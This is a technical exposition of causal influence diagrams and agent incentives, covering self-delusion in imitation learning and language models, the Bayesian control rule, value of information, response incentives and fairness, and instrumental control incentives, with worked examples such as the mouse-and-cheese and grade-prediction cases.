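One can reach the same result without the do-operator by using the agent's own policy. The agent chooses on the basis of the visible history alone, so the probability of each of its actions is the same for every θ and cancels out. The deluded model puts the demonstrators' policy in that place, and their choices did depend on θ. It makes the same mistake as a hospital program that can't see severity but relies on the records of doctors who could. (The rule covers actions already taken. Causal and evidential decision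 theories disagree about choices the agent is still considering.)

Ortega and Braun compare the agent to a statistician who fits a model to data and simulates a new data point from the model. She would not add the simulated point to her data. But if someone uses that point to produce a new measurement, she can learn from the measurement.

Conditioning is harmless when the two sides share no hidden information at the start. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beliefs in feedback* that if the hidden states of two interacting systems are initially independent, they remain independent in the beliefs of an onlooker who sees every exchange. The onlooker updates its beliefs about each system only from that system's outputs, given its inputs. The assumption fails if a demonstrator knows where the prize is before the first move, because the demonstrator's hidden state then depends on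 the environment's.

### The Bayesian control rule

Ortega and Braun arrived at this treatment of actions through an engineering problem. A designer has a list of possible environments, each with a prior probability and a good controller. The designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face, and wants one agent that behaves as much as possible like the controller for that environment. They measure the mismatch by relative entropy, the average number of extra bits needed to encode one system's behaviour using another's predictions.

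If past actions count as ordinary evidence, the agent that minimises this quantity is the deluded one. If they count as interventions, the unique solution is the Bayesian control rule. With m for the environment, it is

P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ) = Σ P(aₜ₊₁ | m, history) · P(m | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ), summed over m

To follow the rule, an agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts as the controller for that environment would, updates its beliefs on the result and repeats. Ortega and colleagues point out that this is Thompson sampling, the baseline in the casino. After one empty left-hand door, the agent would open the left door again with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, compared with 0.70 for the deluded model.

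The rule contains no utility function, and *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) contrasts it with choosing a policy that maximises utility. The agent takes on the controllers' aims and copies their errors. It may also fail to find the right controller. Two environments might be identical wherever one controller goes but differ in a place that only another controller would reach. An agent that switches controllers too soon may never reach that place. The proof of convergence therefore needs extra conditions, one of which is that the accumulated evidence stays within a fixed distance of its average.

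Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a slot machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. They show three twenty-round runs of each method. When the imitator treated its past actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs and pulled the same bad arm 19 times in one of them. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more arms at first and ended on the best one in all three runs.

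### Training a model not to delude itself

A neural network trained to predict sequences has no arrows to delete, so it has to learn the right rule from its training data. The architecture is not the obstacle, since Wu and colleagues prove that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, can approximate a broad class of interactive algorithms, including Thompson sampling, over a fixed number of steps.

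Ortega and colleagues propose training the model with an expert who knows Θ and watches the model act. At each step the model predicts the expert's action, then takes its own action, which goes into the history. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the training penalises the model for having given that action a low probability. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching. For observations they use "factual" teaching, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to what happened. Because the model chose its actions without access to Θ, its actions in these histories carry no information about Θ, and it learns not to treat them as evidence about Θ.

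This requires access to an expert. If the developer has only recordings, the model will eventually open a door that the demonstrator didn't, and the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording in which someone opened that door doesn't help, because the prize may have been elsewhere in that game. Ortega and colleagues stress that more recordings would not solve the problem, which they left open in 2021.

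An imitator that has a causal graph can sometimes succeed using only recordings. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) looks for a set of observed variables at each step on which the imitator can safely base its action. In a simulation in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, where the graph satisfied a graphical test for choosing variables, an imitator that used the test matched the expert's performance. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives an example of why the choice of variables matters. A self-driving system that sees the dashboard may learn to brake whenever the brake light is already on, because in the recordings the light predicts that the driver will keep braking.

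### Do language models have this problem?

People draw on unstated knowledge when they write. A language model that continues their text may treat its own guesses as if an informed person had written them. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the text, and the model continues as though Maxwell were the author.

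Douglas and colleagues tested the mechanism on a small transformer and a padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were always the same and five changed from game to game. The demonstrators knew the whole code, so in the training data the lock opened as soon as they had flipped the last switch. The model could learn only the ten fixed digits, but it also predicted that the lock would open. The gap between its predictions and the truth was 1.39. After further training on its own games, labelled with their real results, the gap fell to 0.18. The share of games in which it found the code barely changed, from 16% to 17%, because it still had no information about the five changing digits.

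Developers also train AI assistants on the assistants' own outputs, so Douglas and colleagues expect assistants to be less prone to self-delusion than pure predictors. Experiments on full-scale language models give only indirect evidence. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total of the numbers as words came in. They then edited the chat history to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were just as susceptible, but models that reason before they answer were not. The model had all the information it needed, so no fact about the task was hidden from it. The hidden variable could be how error-prone the writer is, because someone who has made many mistakes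 is likely to make more.

Results from bandit experiments are closer to those from the runs with five arms. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the small model Gemma 2 2B tended to repeat the most frequent action in its context, even when that action earned low rewards. The 27B version mostly avoided this, but stuck to the best action it had already tried. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models given two equally good options nearly always tried the same one first, and early wins made them persist with it.

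Self-delusion would produce such habits, but so would a tendency to copy what is already in the text. A more direct test would be to show a model the same history twice, once as its own work and once as the work of someone better informed, and check whether its predictions differ as they should.

### Evaluating a plan from other people's records

So far the agent has learned from its own history. A planner may instead want to use records of what others did to predict the outcome of a whole sequence of actions.

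Suppose the hospital adds an earlier course of treatment, T₁, and assigns it by coin flip. T₁ reduces the share of patients who are severe at the next examination from 50% to 30%. The doctors then examine each patient and decide whether to give the second treatment, T₂. The earlier table still gives how often they treat severe and mild cases, and how recovery depends on severity and T₂.

| Plan | Recovery among patients in the records who had these treatments | Recovery if everyone follows the plan |
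|---|---|---|
| Both treatments | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| First only | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Second only | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Neither | 0.74 | 0.50 |

In the records, "first only" looks best for the same reason that the single treatment looked harmful. Adjusting for severity worked for the single treatment, but it fails here. If the analyst weights severe and mild cases by their overall shares, 40% and 60%, the calculated recovery rate with the second treatment is 0.74, with or without the first. The first treatment then seems useless, because its whole benefit comes through its effect on severity, which the calculation holds fixed.

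Pearl and Robins (1995), in *Probabilistic Evaluation of Sequential Plans from Causal Models with Hidden Variables*, give a condition that applies Rule 2 of do-calculus to one action at a time. For each action Aₖ in the plan, the analyst needs a set Zₖ of observed variables, possibly empty, that neither Aₖ nor any later action affects. Zₖ, together with the earlier actions and their sets, must d-separate Aₖ from the outcome in the graph with the arrows out of Aₖ and into later actions removed.

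In the hospital, T₁ needs no variables because a coin decides it, and T₂ needs severity S. The result is

P(r | do(t₁), do(t₂)) = Σ P(s | t₁) · P(r | t₁, s, t₂), summed over s

The first factor lets severity depend on the first treatment, which the ordinary adjustment prevented. The formula would still hold if some hidden aspect of a patient's health affected both severity and recovery, as long as the doctors did not respond to it directly.

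*Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) extends the method to plans whose actions depend on earlier observations. For example, giving the first treatment and then treating only patients who are still severe leads to a recovery rate of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.71.

### Reducing many decisions to one

Many results about CIDs cover diagrams with a single decision. In the fourth post of their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to apply these results to longer interactions. The modeller can fix the policies for all decisions but one, or treat the entire policy as one decision.

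A card game from Douglas and colleagues shows how much the answers can differ. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose next. Every other sequence loses.

The effect of one action depends on the policy that follows it. If the later choices are random, starting with a diamond wins a quarter of the time, so the heart is better. If the later choices are always diamonds, the diamond is better. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) defines an intervention as replacing one action and leaving the rest of the policy unchanged. Everitt, Fox and colleagues object that real policies adapt. An agent that gains a new source of information will probably change its later behaviour too, and an analysis with fixed policies leaves this out.

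**Choosing the whole policy at once.** The best policy is clearly to play three diamonds. But there is now only one decision, so the modeller can no longer ask which step gives the agent an incentive to learn or control something. The method also fails when there are several agents, because no single one of them chooses the whole policy. (For one agent with good enough memory, there is a graphical test for value of information that handles several decisions directly.)

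Predictive models can in effect make the first kind of reduction by accident. Two thirds of random players who win the card game start with a heart. A model trained on random players and asked to play like a winner will therefore start with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would play perfectly after a diamond. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. They prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own wins leads to an optimal policy, if every action starts with a nonzero probability. In this game, the probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, approaching 1.

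### Repeating periods and limited memory

Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, keep the separate decisions and look for points where the problem can be split in two. Their building block is a SCIM that can also restrict which actions are available and have open inputs, which are variables with no function or probability distribution of their own. A modeller can attach one block's outputs to another's inputs. A structural causal decision process (SCDP) attaches a block to itself, so that the variables at the end of one period become the inputs of the next. The discount factor, which sets how much the next period's utility counts, is itself a variable and can change over time.

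In the simplest example, a consumer decides how much to spend now and how much later. Only savings connect the two periods, so the modeller can find the best later decision for each level of savings, then use those results to choose the earlier decision. With 1,000 possible decision rules in each period and ten levels of savings, this takes about 11,000 evaluations instead of a million. This method works if the later decisions, together with what the agent sees when it makes them, d-separate the connecting variables from the later utilities. If past luxury makes present spending less satisfying, past spending must also be a connecting variable.

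SCDPs also make memory part of the model. The usual way to solve a POMDP assumes that the agent combines all its observations into up-to-date beliefs, whereas an agent in an SCDP remembers only what the arrows carry forward. In one of Benthall and Lujan's examples, a consumer sees the total amount of money available but not how much of it comes from a lasting rise in income. Without a memory node, the consumer must judge from the current total alone. Benthall and Lujan then add a memory that can hold a 0 or a 1, and the consumer makes a second decision about what to store in it. In another version, memory is noisy and the consumer chooses the noise level r at a cost of 1/r, much as a firm pays for data storage.

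Benthall and Lujan conclude that SCDPs are strictly more expressive than POMDPs. This is true of POMDPs with ideal belief updating, but a modeller can also restrict a POMDP to policies with limited memory. An SCDP's clearer advantage is that its diagram shows what the agent can remember and what it gives up to do so.

Limited memory also qualifies the rule about an agent's own actions, because the probability of an action cancels out only if the agent still remembers everything it based the action on. Suppose a player in the repeated door game opens the left door, finds nothing, writes "right" on a slip of paper and forgets everything else. Although writing the note was the player's own action, the note is good evidence in the next round that the right-hand door is better, which has probability 0.75 given the note.

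## What would an optimal agent want to know, and what would it respond to?

A mouse that can't tell where the cheese is does best by always going right, and reaches the cheese with probability 0.70. If it can smell where the cheese is before it sets off, the diagram gains an information link C → D, and the best policy is to head for the cheese. This works whenever the mouse doesn't slip, which has probability 0.75, so the smell adds 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05 to its chance of reaching the cheese.

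The value of information of a variable is the best expected utility the agent can achieve if it observes the variable before deciding, minus the best it can achieve if it doesn't. An observation is material if this value is positive. The variable can't be a descendant of the decision, such as where the mouse ends up after it chooses where to go, because adding a link from the variable to the decision would create a cycle.

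The smell is worth so little because it changes the mouse's choice only when the cheese is on the left, which happens one time in ten. It then raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.75. If the cheese were equally likely to be on either side, the smell would be worth 0.25. If the ice were so slippery that the mouse was equally likely to land on either side whatever it chose, the smell would be worth nothing.

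A faint smell can be worth nothing too, even though it is evidence of where the cheese is. Suppose the mouse's nose is right 80% of the time. When it smells cheese on the left, the cheese is still on the right with probability 0.69, so the mouse should go right. The smell is useful only if the nose is right more than 90% of the time. At 95%, the smell is worth 0.025.

### A test on the graph

These values depend on the numbers in the model. Often a designer knows only which variables affect which, and wants to know whether an observation could be useful at all. Everitt and colleagues use a test based on d-separation. An observation X is nonrequisite if

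X ⊥ U_D | D, all other observations

where U_D is the set of utility nodes that the decision D can affect. Otherwise X is requisite. In other words, an observation is nonrequisite if, once the agent knows its other observations and its own choice, the graph leaves no open path from X to any utility it can influence. To test a variable that the agent does not observe yet, one first adds the information link.

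The cheese passes the test because of the arrow C → U. If a cook K decides where the cheese goes, the diagram gains an arrow K → C. When the mouse can smell exactly where the cheese is, C blocks the path from K to U, and the cook is nonrequisite. When the smell is faint, the path stays open, and knowing who was cooking may help the mouse.

An observation can also be requisite only because the agent makes another one. Suppose someone encrypts a one-bit message by flipping the bit if a coin lands heads. The agent sees the encrypted bit and gets a utility of 1 for stating the message correctly. The coin alone gives no information about the message, but the encrypted bit is a collider between the coin and the message, so observing it opens the path between them. An agent that sees both always succeeds, while an agent that sees only the encrypted bit succeeds half of the time. Seeing the coin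 therefore raises expected utility by 0.5, but only if the agent also sees the encrypted bit.

### What a passed or failed test establishes

Everitt and colleagues prove that this test is sound and complete when there is a single decision. Soundness means that a variable that fails the test has no value of information in any model with that graph, whatever the model's functions and probabilities. Completeness means that every variable that passes has positive value of information in at least one such model, so no test that uses only the graph could correctly rule out more variables.

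**Soundness.** Suppose a mouse smells the cheese, sees who is cooking, and follows an optimal policy. We can change the policy so that the mouse always acts as it would if Alice were cooking. Given the smell, each direction has the same expected utility whoever is cooking, so a direction that is best when Alice cooks is also best when Bob cooks. The new policy is therefore also optimal, and it doesn't need the information link from the cook.

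If several observations are nonrequisite, the agent can ignore all of them at once. This needs its own argument, because two observations can each be redundant given the other without both being redundant. Two perfect noses are an example. The mouse could lose either one at no cost, but not both. The graph test avoids this trap, because each nose has an open path to the utility through the cheese, so both count as requisite. (They also show that a requisite observation can be immaterial.)

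**Completeness.** The proof must construct a model for any graph that passes. Such a graph contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node and an open path from X to the same node. In the simplest case, a fair coin determines both X and the right answer, and the agent gets utility for matching the coin. It can match the coin every time if it sees X and can only guess otherwise. If the open path contains colliders, each one works like the encrypted bit, showing whether the coins on either side of it agree. The agent needs X to decode the first coin, then the next, and so on up to the one it has to match.

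Completeness does not follow from what was already known about d-separation. An open path guarantees that X and the utility are dependent in some model, but dependence isn't enough. The faint smell, for example, is evidence about the cheese but never changes the best choice. Everitt and colleagues criticise a 1999 proof by Nielsen and Jensen for this gap. In the standard result on d-separation, the modeller can also choose the probabilities at every node, whereas here the agent's optimisation determines what happens at D.

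### Response incentives

An optimal agent's behaviour can depend on variables it never sees. Everitt and colleagues say that a policy responds to a variable X if some intervention do(X = x) would change the decision for at least one setting of the noise. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

The graphical test for response incentives first deletes the information links from all nonrequisite observations to get the minimal reduction of the diagram. A response incentive on X is possible if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to D. The test is sound and complete in the same sense as before. Deleting the links also makes an optimal policy easier to find, because each extra yes-or-no observation squares the number of deterministic policies.

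Suppose Alice always puts the cheese on the right, Bob always puts it on the left, and Alice cooks nine days out of ten. The mouse doesn't see the cook.

| Variable | Can the mouse smell the cheese? | Value of information | Response incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | yes | 0.05 | yes |
| Cheese | no | 0.05 | no |
| Cook | yes | 0 | yes |
| Cook | no | 0.05 | no |

If the mouse can smell the cheese, replacing Alice with Bob as the cook changes where the mouse goes, although the mouse wouldn't benefit from knowing who is cooking. If it can't smell anything, it would benefit from knowing about either variable but responds to neither.

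The definition requires every optimal policy to respond to the variable. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can't smell it but can hear an unrelated bell. All policies then do equally well, including "go left when the bell rings", so the bell has no response incentive, but an optimal mouse might still respond to it. A failed test therefore shows only that some optimal policy ignores the variable, not that a trained system will.

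The test for response incentives also requires the arrows to be causal, while the test for value of information does not. Suppose a pilot sees the fuel gauge from the earlier example before deciding whether to fly. In the graph tank → gauge → decision, the tank can have a response incentive, since filling it would change the reading and so the decision. If the modeller reverses the first arrow, the graph still permits the same probability distributions, and the gauge is still requisite. But no directed path then runs from the tank to the decision, so the test would wrongly rule out any effect of filling the tank on the decision.

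Response incentives are desirable for some variables and not for others. For example, designers want an agent to have a response incentive on a shutdown command, but not on an applicant's race.

### Predicting grades

In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school. Its utility is accuracy, which depends on the predicted and the actual grade. In this imaginary cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects their education, and their education affects their grade. Gender has no effect on any of these:

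- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade

Given the high school and the prediction, no open path runs from gender to accuracy, so gender is nonrequisite and the minimal reduction drops its link to the prediction. The high school is requisite because it has an open path to accuracy through education. This leaves the directed path race → high school → predicted grade, so the diagram allows a response incentive on race but not on gender.

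Suppose, for example, that there are two racial groups of equal size. In one group, 80% of students attend North High, where the average grade is 70. In the other group, only 20% do. Everyone else attends South High, where the average is 60. If the model minimises squared error, it predicts 70 for North High students and 60 for South High students. Its average prediction is therefore 68 for the first group and 62 for the second, even though race is not one of its inputs.

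Response incentives are closely related to counterfactual fairness, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute A if

P(D_{A=a′} = d | o, a) = P(D = d | o, a)

for every decision d, every set of observations o that can occur with attribute a, and every alternative value a′. Here D_{A=a′} is the decision the person would have received if their attribute had been a′. The grade predictor violates this. Some students at South High would have gone to North High if their race had been different, and the model would have predicted 70 for them instead of 60.

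Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. If there is no response incentive, some optimal policy never responds to the attribute, so it is fair. It is less obvious that a fair optimal policy rules out a response incentive, because the policy can randomise. Changing the attribute might then change the decision for a particular person without changing the probability of any decision. The randomness can be removed by listing the possible decisions in a fixed order and always taking the first one that the policy sometimes takes. The resulting policy is still optimal and does not respond to the attribute.

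The theorem distinguishes unfairness that is possible from unfairness that the objective rewards. Kusner and colleagues' graphical condition depends only on whether the attribute is an ancestor of the decision. In the university's diagram, both race and gender are ancestors, so a predictor could be unfair with respect to either, but only unfairness with respect to race can make it more accurate.

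Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the model's access to the high school. Then no path leads from race to the prediction. With the invented numbers, the model now predicts 65 for everyone, and its mean squared error rises by 25.

The redesign also gives race a positive value of information. When the model saw the high school, race added no information about grades. Now, knowing applicants' race would let the model predict 68 for one group and 62 for the other, reducing its squared error by 9. If the university later adds an input that correlates with race, such as a postcode, the model can use it to reduce its error. Everitt and colleagues recommend checking value of information to catch such problems early.

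### When fair labels produce unfair predictions

The gap between the groups' predicted grades matches a real gap in their grades. A predictor can also make a gap larger, or create one where none existed. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, measure this as the gap in predictions minus the gap in the labels, which are the true outcomes that the model learns to predict. With Y for the label, Ŷ for the prediction, and a₀ and a₁ for the two groups, their measure is

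|E(Ŷ | a₁) − E(Ŷ | a₀)| − |E(Y | a₁) − E(Y | a₀)|

They call this introduced total variation, and it depends partly on how the training scores errors. In one of their examples, 80% of male job applicants have a degree in maths and 20% in statistics, and for women the figures are reversed. On a hiring test, 51% of maths graduates and 49% of statistics graduates pass, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 0.012. If the model minimises squared error, it predicts 0.51 for maths graduates and 0.49 for statistics graduates, which reproduces the gap. If it has to predict "pass" or "fail" and only the number of mistakes counts, it predicts that all the maths graduates will pass and all the statistics graduates will fail, which widens the gap between men and women to 0.60.

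If errors can be scored in any way, the graph allows an incentive to widen the gap if and only if some requisite observation is d-connected to the sensitive attribute. Under squared error, or any other score for which the best prediction is the expected label, the incentive also requires that the model does not observe the attribute and that the graph allows the attribute to have value of information. Giving the model the sensitive attribute therefore removes the incentive under these scores.

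Ashurst and colleagues illustrate this with a music course. Half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. At the end of the course, 95% of students with high aptitude pass the final test and 5% of those with low aptitude do, so men and women pass equally often. The model predicts the final result from an initial test that is biased against women: all men with high aptitude pass it, but only 90% of such women. Of the students with low aptitude, 5% pass it. These are the best predictions under squared error:

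| Student | Prediction if the model doesn't see gender | Prediction if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Woman who passed the initial test | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Woman who failed it | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Man who passed it | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Man who failed it | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Average for women | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Average for men | 0.52 | 0.50 |

A model that takes gender as an input can correct for the bias in the initial test, and the gap of 0.04 disappears. But women who passed the test get a slightly lower prediction than before, and Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that these women may consider this unfair. The fix also fails if the school turns the predictions into yes-or-no decisions with a cut-off at 0.5, because the school would then accept exactly those who passed the initial test, which is 52.5% of the men and 47.5% of the women.

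This remedy adds an input, while the university's removed one, and the two meet different standards of fairness. The prediction for a music student still depends on gender, so the model that takes gender as an input is counterfactually unfair even though the group averages are equal.

Equal or shrinking gaps can also hide a problem. Suppose human reviewers score maths and statistics degrees at 5 each, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. A model learns to imitate their scores from the applicant's degree alone. If men make up 80% of the mathematicians and 20% of the statisticians, the model gives maths 5.6 and statistics 4.4. The gap between men and women shrinks from 2 to 0.72, so the model introduces no total variation. Yet it scores statistics lower because more women study it, which the reviewers did not do. To detect this, Ashurst and colleagues compare the effects of gender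 that pass through the degree, using the same kind of nested counterfactual that isolated the effect of a user's opinions on clicks.

Passing these tests is weak evidence of a real incentive unless the model's numbers are also known. For each of the two tests, Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random six-variable models whose graphs passed. The best predictor widened the gap by more than 0.01 in 20% of the models when only the number of mistakes counted, and in 16% under scores like squared error. Real systems aren't random draws, so these percentages don't estimate how common the problem is in practice.

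### Several decisions

With several decisions, the value of information for one of them is still the difference between the best expected utility with and without the link, but the agent can adjust all of its decision rules in response. Testing each link once is no longer enough, because removing one link can make another nonrequisite. Suppose a student takes notes on a textbook and later sits an exam with both the notes and the book on the desk. The notes are nonrequisite for the answers, since the book contains everything in them. The link from the book to the note-taking decision seems requisite at first, because the notes might affect the grade. But after the link from the notes to the answers is removed, the notes can't affect the grade, so the link from the book to the note-taking decision becomes nonrequisite too.

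The minimal reduction of a diagram with several decisions is what remains after deleting nonrequisite links, in any order, until there are none left. Nilsson and Lauritzen showed in 2000 that a deleted link never has any value if the diagram has sufficient recall. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved the converse, that if a link from a chance variable survives, some model with that graph gives it a positive value.

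Sufficient recall, or solubility, means that the decisions can be ordered so that the agent can choose the best rule for each one without knowing the rules it used for earlier ones. Formally, each decision gets an extra parent representing its decision rule. Each decision, together with what the agent observes when making it, must d-separate the earlier rules from the utilities that the decision can affect. An agent with perfect memory always meets this condition, as does an MDP agent that sees the current state and forgets everything else.

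The proof is harder than with one decision, because a later decision can make an earlier one's information unnecessary. A game adapted from van Merwijk and colleagues shows this. Someone tosses a coin. Two sealed envelopes are marked "heads" and "tails", and each contains a card that is equally likely to be red or black. The agent opens one envelope. It then looks at the coin and the card, and names an envelope and a colour. It scores a point if the envelope it names matches the coin, and another if the colour it names matches the card in that envelope.

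If the agent sees the coin before opening an envelope, it opens the matching one and scores 2. If it doesn't, it opens the wrong envelope half of the time. When that happens, its best option is to name the matching envelope and guess the colour, which scores 1.5 on average. Its overall average is then 1.75, so seeing the coin early is worth 0.25.

If the game awarded no point for the colour, seeing the coin early would be worth nothing, because the agent could look at it later and still name the matching envelope. To show that an early observation can matter, the proof has to make the best choice at each later decision depend on the earlier one. Van Merwijk and colleagues do this for any number of decisions by building a tree of such subproblems and solving it from the last decision back to the first.

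One application is a robot that receives orders from a human. The orders pass the test, which supports an earlier claim that such a robot can learn about its reward from the orders. Extending response incentives to several decisions was left for future work.

Their theorem does not cover links from one decision to another. Suppose a person wants to take a matching left and right glove from separate drawers. The link from the first choice to the second is requisite, but the person doesn't need to look at the first glove if they always take black ones. More generally, Lee and Bareinboim prove in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* that there is always a deterministic optimal policy. Under such a policy, anyone who knows what a decision was based on can work out the decision, so observing it adds no information.

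### Notes from an agent that forgets

The notes matter if the student may bring them to the exam but not the book. Say the exam has one true-or-false question, with each answer equally likely to be correct, and the notes have room for a single mark. The book affects the notes, the notes affect the answer, and the grade depends on whether the answer agrees with the book. A student who writes the correct answer, "T" or "F", in the notes and copies it in the exam always gets the question right. Without the notes, the student would be right half of the time. Seeing the earlier decision now raises the expected grade by 0.5, because it carries information the student can't get any other way.

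This diagram lacks sufficient recall. The best way to read the mark depends on the rule for writing it, since a student could just as well write "T" for false and "F" for true. Improving one rule at a time can therefore get stuck. For example, if the student leaves the notes blank and never consults them, changing only one of these habits brings no benefit.

Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, use a diagram with this structure to show the limits of existing tests. Van Merwijk and colleagues' theorem does not apply to it. Lee and Bareinboim's more general test can identify useless links even without sufficient recall, but it can't rule out the link in question, and nobody had shown that every link it fails to rule out can matter.

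Carey and colleagues prove part of this. In their theorem, every observation in a diagram can be material, including observations of earlier decisions, if three conditions hold throughout:

- Every decision can affect the utility.
- Every observation has an open path to the utility, given the decision it informs and the other observations available at that point.
- Every observation still has such a path given all the agent's other decisions and observations at any time, along with any decisions that follow from them.

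The proof again constructs a model. Its main technique is to make the observation carry more bits than the agent's other observations could pass along, so the agent can't get the same information from them.

The other conditions in Lee and Bareinboim's test are harder to prove necessary. In one diagram that the theorem doesn't cover, Carey and colleagues kept an observation useful by adding noise to a variable that would otherwise have revealed it. The agent could then achieve an expected utility of 10.99 with the observation and at most 10.95 without it. This method stopped working when they added two more decisions to the diagram, because the agent could make those decisions the same if the missing bit was 0 and different if it was 1. By observing both at a later decision, the agent could recover the bit and achieve the new maximum of 11 without the observation. As of 2024, Carey and colleagues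 had no general way to prevent an agent from encoding information in its other decisions, and they left open whether Lee and Bareinboim's test is complete.

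## What would an optimal agent want to control?

The mouse reaches the cheese with probability 0.70 by always going right. If it could also set its own position, it would put itself on the right and succeed with probability 0.90. If it could set the cheese's location instead, it would put the cheese on the right and head there, succeeding whenever it doesn't slip, which has probability 0.75.

The value of control of a variable X is the gain in best achievable expected utility if the agent could choose the function for X as well as its policy:

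max E(U | policy π, function g for X) − max E(U | policy π)

The maximum on the left is over both π and g. The function g is a soft intervention, so it can depend on X's parents and noise. For the mouse, controlling its position is worth 0.20 and controlling the cheese is worth 0.05.

An agent can gain more by setting a variable to a function than by fixing it at a constant. If a mouse can smell where the cheese is, fixing its position at "right" would raise its probability of success from 0.75 to 0.90, but the function X = D, which means removing the ice, would let it reach the cheese every time. If the mouse's nose is correct only 80% of the time, making the nose always report "right" gains nothing, while making it accurate raises the probability of success from 0.70 to 0.75.

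Everitt and colleagues prove that a single-decision diagram allows positive value of control for X if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node. The path may go through the decision, D. The nose affects the utility only through D, so the mouse would want to control the nose for the information it provides. The test uses the minimal reduction because, in the full diagram, even a useless observation such as an unrelated bell has a path through D to the utility.

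A variable X that fails the test has no value of control. Suppose the agent replaces the function for X with any function g. The graph is unchanged, so some optimal policy still ignores all nonrequisite observations. Under that policy, X cannot affect the utility, so the agent would do equally well with X's original function. A variable that passes may still have no value of control in a particular model. For example, if the mouse can smell the cheese perfectly, it succeeds with probability 0.75 whether or not it decides where the cheese goes.

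An optimal agent may want to observe a variable without wanting to control it. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) imagine a system that recommends a calorie intake to keep a user fit but sees only the user's step count. Dirty gym clothes would give the system further evidence of exercise, but dirtying them without exercise would not make the user fitter.

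### Instrumental control incentives

The mouse would benefit from controlling the cheese, but nothing it does affects where the cheese is. Everitt and colleagues define a narrower concept for variables that the agent's decision can influence. X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is an alternative decision d such that

E(U_{X_d} | o) ≠ E(U | o)

for some observations o that can occur. U_{X_d} is a nested counterfactual. The agent acts as its policy dictates, but X takes the value it would have had in the same run if the agent had chosen d. The decision d therefore reaches the utility only by way of X.

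The mouse's optimal decision is "right", and the alternative is "left". If the mouse's position were what it would be after choosing left, its expected utility would be 0.30 instead of 0.70, so its position has an instrumental control incentive. The cheese's position has no such incentive because it would be the same after either choice, which leaves the expected utility at 0.70.

In this diagram, the decision affects the utility only through the mouse's position, so sending the mouse left would also give 0.30. To separate the two calculations, suppose setting off to the right takes the mouse through a cold draught, which lowers its utility by 0.10 whether or not it then slips. Going right now gives 0.60 and going left still gives 0.30. If the mouse goes right but ends up where it would have been after choosing left, it gets 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

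Statisticians call the difference of −0.40 the natural indirect effect of the decision through position. An instrumental control incentive on X means that the indirect effect through X is nonzero under every optimal policy. The total effect of switching to "left" is only −0.30, because the mouse also avoids the draught.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this more intuitively by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that has all the other effects. X has an instrumental control incentive if the copy that works through X affects utility. A mouse that could set the copies separately would choose "right" for its position and "left" for everything else, and so get 0.70 without feeling the draught.

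### The graphical test

A single-decision diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node, which may be X itself.

One direction has a short proof. If there is no such path, at least one of its two halves is missing:

- **No path from D to X.** Changing the decision leaves X as it was in every run, so X_d = X and U_{X_d} = U.
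- **No path from X to any utility node.** Changing X leaves the utility as it was in every run, so again U_{X_d} = U.

The two expected utilities are therefore equal under every policy, and there is no incentive.

For the other direction, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, construct a model for any graph that has the path. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have under decision 0, the utility would be 0.

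This test doesn't need the minimal reduction. A path that starts at D cannot use an information link, because that would take it back to D.

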